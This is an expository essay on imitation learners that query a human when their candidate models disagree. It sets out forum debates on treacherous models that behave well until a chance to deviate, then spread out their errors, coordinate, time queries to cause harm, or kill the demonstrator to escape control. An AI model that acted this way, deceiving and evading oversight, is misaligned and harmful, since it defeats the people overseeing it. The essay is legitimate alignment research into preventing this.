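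In the mathematics, the manager also has unlimited time to answer. Suppose the steel tender closes at five o'clock while she is on a flight, and a model causes a query at that moment by making an unusual prediction. The imitator can either wait for her, in which case the firm misses the deadline, or use its best guess and lose the protection that the query was supposed to provide. Comparing the outcome with what she would have done on the plane offers little reassurance, because she would not have been on the flight if she had still been placing all the orders.

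Christiano asked whether many safe systems might all stop to wait for help at once. Stopping is safe only if the decisions can wait. If 10,000 firms used the same imitator, one unfamiliar event in the steel market could lead it to query 10,000 managers on the same morning.

### Networks that make the same mistake

The exact algorithm takes too much computation to run with a rich collection of models, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* described a practical approximation as an open problem in 2024. An obvious substitute is to train several neural networks and query the manager when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Menda and colleagues in which an imitator became more robust by deferring to the demonstrator when the models in an ensemble disagreed enough. However, that experiment used an environment that restarted.

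Hubinger objected in the 2021 discussion that such networks may share flaws. Another commenter suggested one possible cause, citing research suggesting that image classifiers can be fooled because they rely on patterns that people don't notice but that do help predict the labels in their training data. Networks that learn from the same data could easily pick up the same patterns. The commenter still thought an ensemble would be safer than a single network, but didn't think it would solve the inner alignment problem.

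A small amount of correlation between the networks' errors can remove most of the benefit. Suppose each of five networks has a 1% chance of wrongly predicting that the manager will choose Firm Z. If the errors are independent, all five make this mistake together once in ten billion decisions. If one error in ten comes from a cause that affects every network, they all make it together about once in a thousand decisions, and each time the imitator signs with Firm Z without asking for help.

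Hubinger also cited evidence that separately trained networks become more alike as they get larger, so the problem may grow as systems improve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about using AI agents for safety research. Agents that share weights, training processes and data produce findings with correlated uncertainties. If people treat those findings as independent, their overall conclusion can be badly wrong even when no single piece of evidence is.

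The guarantee of Cohen and colleagues requires only that one model in the top set be right, since a single low probability is enough to cause a query. The models' errors don't have to be independent, so an ensemble could work if it reliably included one good model of the manager, however similar the others were. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* expresses reluctance to endorse an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant peaks of the posterior, meaning the clusters of explanations that fit the data well.

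Kosoy suggested searching directly for the missing explanation. For each prediction, developers could train another network to give the opposite answer, then compare its training time or the size of its parameters with those of the original networks. Suppose the new network could fit the manager's past orders and reject Firm Z almost as easily as the original networks fit them and accepted it. The imitator would then have a reason to ask the manager, even though the original networks all agreed. Kosoy offered this as one of several speculative ideas and said she was still nowhere near a solution.

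## Rival models that each wait for one good moment

Suppose the purchasing manager always makes the same choice given the same history. If her true policy is in the imitator's top set, a treacherous model's first false prediction leads to a query, and her answer eliminates the model. But if a million treacherous models each wait for a different order, she may have to answer a million questions, and the imitator would then save her little or no work.

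### A thousand models and a thousand contracts

Paul Christiano described a hard case in the comments on michaelcohen's post. Suppose the imitator starts with 1,000 equally weighted models of the manager, only one of them correct, and faces 1,000 contracts that could each ruin the firm. On each of 999 contracts, a different wrong model disagrees with all the others. On the remaining contract, all the wrong models predict the same ruinous choice, and only the correct model disagrees. The imitator doesn't know which contract this is.

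At every contract, then, it finds one model disagreeing with all the rest. It has to ask the manager every time, because at one contract the lone model is right. Most of her answers eliminate a single model, but her answer at the dangerous contract eliminates all the remaining wrong models at once. If that contract comes halfway through, she will have answered about 500 questions by then, and if it comes last, 999.

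The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to the number of models, or equivalently to one divided by the true model's prior weight. Cohen agreed that his algorithm could do no better in this case, and said the bound he had proved was worse. If half the remaining models had been wrong at each query, ten answers would have been enough. Cohen and colleagues also write in their paper that the weight on the true model rises very slightly when one model errs at each step, but nearly doubles when half of them err together.

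### Kosoy's rule for when to ask

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a rule that makes the number of queries depend mainly on how much weight the treacherous models have. Her sketch assumes two possible actions and models that make definite predictions. It also assumes that the developers know a lower bound, δ, on the true model's prior weight and an upper bound, ε, on the treacherous models' combined prior weight. The developers discard every model with a prior weight below δ.

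For the steel contract, the program adds up the prior weights of the surviving models that predict the first mill, and does the same for the second. It signs with the mill with the larger total if the totals differ by more than ε, or if no surviving model predicts the other mill. Otherwise it asks the manager and discards every model that her answer contradicts.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the weights are 0.7 for the first mill and 0.3 for the second. Even if treacherous models supply 0.1 of the 0.7, the first mill still leads by 0.6 to 0.3 among the honest models, so the program signs. After several queries, the surviving weights might be 0.11 and 0.04. The first mill is still ahead, but honest models may supply only 0.01 of its weight, so the program asks.

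To count the queries, let P be the total surviving weight. The program asks only when the two sides differ by at most ε, so each side has at least (P − ε)/2. The manager's answer removes one side and leaves at most (P + ε)/2. Each query therefore at least halves the amount by which the total exceeds ε:

new P − ε ≤ (P − ε)/2

P starts at no more than 1, so it falls to 2ε or less after about log₂(1/ε) queries. From then on, a query may remove only a single model. But every model has a weight of at least δ, so there can be at most 2ε/δ of these later queries. Altogether,

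number of queries ≤ log₂(1/ε) + 2ε/δ,

after rounding the logarithm up. Kosoy gives the total as roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ, ignoring constant factors. The table shows both parts when δ is one in a million.

| Weight of treacherous models (ε) | Queries while the weight halves | Later queries, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 20 | 2 |
| One in 10,000 | 14 | 200 |
| One in 100 | 7 | 20,000 |

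Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for deterministic demonstrators. For people who act partly at random, he expected the number to grow with the square of ε/δ, so a ratio of 1,000 could require about a million. The rule doesn't help in his example of 1,000 contracts, where treacherous models have 99.9% of the weight.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Kosoy's program can act without the true model's agreement. Once one side's lead exceeds ε, honest models that are wrong about the manager can outvote the model that is right. Kosoy therefore had to assume that any predictor built only from honest models is safe, and she wanted a formal justification for that assumption.

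She had already pointed out a problem with a similar assumption, that it is safe to follow any honest model at any given time. A sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless model. For example, one honest model might predict that the manager will buy all her steel from one mill but insist on a clause that lets her cancel. Another might predict that she will split the steel between two mills without the clause. Either plan would protect the firm. But if the program follows the first model when it chooses the mill and the second when it negotiates the terms, the firm ends up with a single supplier and no way to cancel.

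The imitator of Cohen and colleagues is stricter, because it takes an action by itself only if every model in the top set might take it. A manager who had just given up her second mill would insist on the clause, so if her true policy is in the top set, the imitator asks her rather than going ahead with a contract that lacks the clause.

Kosoy suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy has a high *Kolmogorov complexity* relative to the demonstrator, meaning that even a program with a complete description of the manager would need many extra bits to specify the strategy. But this assumption may be false for simple goals. The main theorem of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* depends on instructions such as "maximise recorded savings" being short.

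### How much weight treacherous models might have

The ratio ε/δ dominates Kosoy's count unless it is small. Christiano assigned significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. A trillion managers, each answering one question per second, would need about 40 billion years to answer 2¹⁰⁰ questions.

A ratio that large requires only a small difference in program length. If every extra bit halves a model's prior weight, a treacherous model that is 100 bits shorter than the intended one has 2¹⁰⁰ times its weight. In a trillion-bit model, 100 bits is one part in ten billion. Christiano would have been surprised if the shortest models of each kind were so close in length, unless a model's skills can be separated very cleanly from its values.

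Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter than the treacherous one. He reasoned that a treacherous model has to work out what the manager would do and then decide when to lie, so the part that works out the truth should be a simpler model by itself. Christiano replied that part of a program can take more bits to write out than the whole program. For example, a short program can unpack a compressed file and run the result, which would be longer if written out directly. He added that if Cohen were right, developers could use the simplest model and would need no further solution to inner alignment. Cohen said this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case it was wrong.

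Cohen also argued that a treacherous model with a huge weight isn't necessarily hard to remove, because one query stops a single model even if it has a million times the weight of the true one. Christiano answered that if a model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, about 2¹⁰⁰ variants of it are also shorter, since one could add garbage or useful bits to it.

Garbage bits wouldn't lead to more queries, however, because the copies would all make the same false prediction at the same order, and one answer would eliminate them all. The extra bits matter only if they change when or how the models err. But 14 bits are enough to specify any of 10,000 orders, so a 100-bit advantage provides more than enough bits for models that wait for different orders.

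Cohen called the case where models fail one at a time "pretty preposterous" in the real world. If the imitator's first observation were a paragraph of his comment, he expected that at least half of the models with more prior weight than the truth would have predicted something else. As long as that continues, each observation roughly halves the weight of the wrong models, and even a tiny starting weight on the truth grows quickly. When the halving stops, the remaining rivals are models that can predict correctly but choose not to. The weight on the truth then depends on how the truth compares with those rivals, not on its tiny starting value.

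Christiano agreed that the number of queries would grow only logarithmically for a while, but thought logarithmic growth had to end if there were any treacherous models. Cohen thought it might continue if a constant share of them kept erring at the same time. The table shows how many queries it would take to remove a million equally weighted treacherous models.

| Share of remaining models that err at each query | Queries |
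|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 10% | About 131 |
| 1% | About 1,375 |
| 0.1% | About 13,800 |
| One model at a time | 1,000,000 |

Even a share of 1% would make the problem manageable. Cohen admitted that anything like this might be hard to prove without just assuming it.

### Whether good moments attract a crowd

Cohen expected treacherous models to err together because some decisions matter much more than others. If the steel contract is the best opportunity in the manager's career, many models will choose it, and a single query will remove them all. The models would cause her more trouble by spreading out, but Cohen described spreading out as a public good. A model that gives up the steel contract to lie about gloves helps other models by exhausting her, but gains nothing itself.

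Christiano thought competent models would, out of self-interest, avoid opportunities that many other models were targeting. If a false prediction about a $10 million contract has a 99.99% chance of causing a query, the opportunity is worth only $1,000 to a treacherous model, while a $20,000 order with a 10% chance of a query is worth $18,000. He compared the models to firms choosing where to sell. If so many sell in one country that profits there disappear, some should move to another.

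He then put a lower limit on the damage. Suppose the developers allow only a billion queries, there are a billion competent treacherous models, and whatever the models gain, the developers lose. The developers must then lose at least the value of the billionth-best opportunity. Otherwise, one of the billion best opportunities passed without a query, and some model made a mistake by not taking it. If queries are partly random, a similar argument works with two billion models. At least one of the two billion best opportunities has no more than a 50% chance of a query, so the expected gain from taking it is at least half the value of the two-billionth-best opportunity.

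The same reasoning applies to a firm that can make at most 100 queries and has 200 treacherous models. If the 200th-best opportunity is worth $100,000, the firm should expect to lose at least $50,000. If only two contracts matter and every other order is worth $50 or less, the reasoning guarantees an expected loss of at most $25. Christiano's limit is therefore strongest when there are more valuable opportunities than queries, and weakest when a few decisions account for nearly all the value, which is also when a policy gains most by concentrating its deviation.

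Cohen replied that the imitator doesn't have to guess which opportunities to watch, because the treacherous models make their predictions first and a disagreement causes the query. Every order is therefore watched while an honest model remains in the top set. A treacherous model could wait for others to use up the manager's patience. If the developers then raised α to reduce queries, the top set would shrink and might lose the honest model. But some model would have to go first, and Cohen asked which ones would volunteer, comparing them to soldiers who face certain death so that the ones behind them can win.

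The disagreement depends partly on what happens when the manager stops answering queries. Christiano's limit assumes a fixed number of queries, whereas the algorithm of Cohen and colleagues keeps sending them for as long as the models disagree. Cohen said he cared about the long-run percentage of decisions that need a query, not the total. A million queries spread over a billion decisions would be 0.1%. A model that waited forever would be harmless, since it would always predict the manager correctly. But if the firm stopped sending her questions after the hundredth, treacherous models that had waited until then could deviate without her being consulted.

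### Models that cooperate or share aims

Evan Hubinger asked why the treacherous models couldn't coordinate well enough to spread out their errors. Cohen answered that each model has only one chance to err and can't affect the others. If some models hold back from the steel contract, a selfish model benefits from their restraint as much as they do. Some decision theories recommend cooperating with agents whose reasoning would lead them to cooperate too, but these models couldn't limit the benefits of their restraint to such agents.

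Hubinger replied that the collection also contains models that cooperate regardless. Selfish models would make their one error early and disappear, leaving the cooperators. In michaelcohen's comment section, Hubinger imagined the cooperators copying the manager perfectly until they had so much of the weight that the imitator no longer used the true model. They would then all err at once.

Cohen objected that models built to cooperate might need longer programs, which would lower their prior weight. He compared the selfish models to people who pick fruit from public trees just before it ripens, leaving none for those who wait. He also said the true model would never leave the top set if α was low enough, and that the wait would not be long if α was too high.

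A model that perfectly copies the true model's predictions can't push it out, because the ratio between their weights stays the same. If the true model drops out, the cause must be something else, such as an α that was too large from the start or a run of luck for a model that predicts differently.

Another commenter, Ofer, suggested that treacherous models might help one another because they share some aims. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of taking control by itself and will otherwise be shut down with the whole experiment. It would prefer to let another treacherous model take control if it valued that result at more than a thousandth of its own success. For example, models that favoured different subsidiaries of the same steel company might sacrifice themselves for one another, providing the volunteers that Cohen thought were missing. Cohen accepted that some models might reason this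 way but expected them to have little total weight. He thought a typical treacherous model would value a world run by a random rival about as little as one run by people.

### The demonstrator with a hammer

Koen Holtman showed how models with different aims could act together without any agreement. In his example, a demonstrator works alone with a machine and keeps a big hammer to smash it if it misbehaves. Ten billion policies imitate her until she becomes distracted, and then all but the true one kill her. Each of the others has its own reward function, but they all use the same detailed forecast of the world.

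Until she is distracted, every policy can best pursue its own goal by doing exactly what she expects. They all foresee the moment when a single action could kill her before she can reach the hammer, and they all choose that action. Their goals lead to different behaviour only afterwards.

Cohen expected treacherous models with different goals to make different false predictions, since otherwise they couldn't have different effects. Holtman's policies have different goals but all make the same false prediction, because each needs to remove the same obstacle first. They also all choose the same moment, which Cohen did expect. If the true policy is in the top set, its disagreement with the other policies causes a query, and the demonstrator's answer eliminates all the others at once.

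Which policies the top set includes therefore depends on α. At 10⁻⁴, the set can hold only 10⁴ of the 10¹⁰ policies and almost certainly omits the true one, while at 10⁻¹⁰ or below it includes them all. A value in between helps little, since at 10⁻⁸ the true policy has only a 1% chance of being included.

The failure in Holtman's example doesn't contradict the theorems. The true policy has a prior weight of 10⁻¹⁰, and Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below that. With α at 10⁻⁴, their theorems don't guarantee that the true policy stays in the top set. With α at 10⁻¹⁰, the imitator would need only one query in this example, although the general bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about 5 × 10⁴¹ for two possible actions.

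Holtman accepted that a small enough α prevents the disaster. He thought that if developers wanted a larger α to make the imitator learn faster, they would have to give the true policy more prior weight than the treacherous ones. Favouring short programs wouldn't be enough, because many reward functions have shorter descriptions than the one the demonstrator follows. He was somewhat more hopeful about a policy that only had to copy how people make paperclips than about more general tasks.

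A very small α also means running an enormous number of models. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* estimates how many it would take to include an exact copy of a person's brain. Even if the brain had only 100 neurons with ten meaningfully different settings each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities.

### Using queries to do harm

According to the same essay, a decisive problem is that treacherous models still control when the imitator asks for help. If the top set includes an honest model, the treacherous models can't choose the imitator's actions, but they can trigger a query at any time. They might choose a moment when the manager will answer badly, or when the interruption itself does harm.

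Developers also couldn't be sure that a long training period would remove all such models. In theory, a short program can wait an extraordinarily long time before it makes an error. The essay puts the limit on this wait at the *busy beaver function*, the longest that any program of a given length can run before stopping. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so the imitator might need help at any point in the future.

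Cohen answered that causing a query rarely gives a model much influence. Suppose the manager is tired and would make a poor choice, and ninety-nine honest models predict it. If a treacherous model predicts the same choice, the imitator makes it without asking her. If the treacherous model predicts a different one, the imitator queries the manager, who makes the same poor choice. For decisions that need preparation, the imitator could warn her a few steps before it was likely to query her, although this would cause some false alarms.

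A treacherous model might also signal through the timing of a query, but it can err only once before her answer eliminates it. The timing of one query among 10,000 orders conveys about 13 bits of information. Twenty queries could convey about 200 bits, or roughly 25 typed characters, but only if the models coordinated, and any other model could spoil the message with a query of its own. Cohen suggested that the imitator could also add random queries, perhaps at one decision in a million. He doubted that even a billion well-timed requests for help could cause human extinction.

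He considered the method a real improvement because a single treacherous model might derail an ordinary Bayesian predictor, while derailing this one would take a large majority of treacherous models with the same aims. Holtman's example suggests that the treacherous models need to agree on only one action. A commenter on the essay, apparently Kosoy, also thought that requiring models to agree could control those that attack through their predictions, if the prior was good enough. The commenter expected that developers would have to give up some capability for this safety, and would decide how much partly based on the danger from competing, unaligned AI systems.
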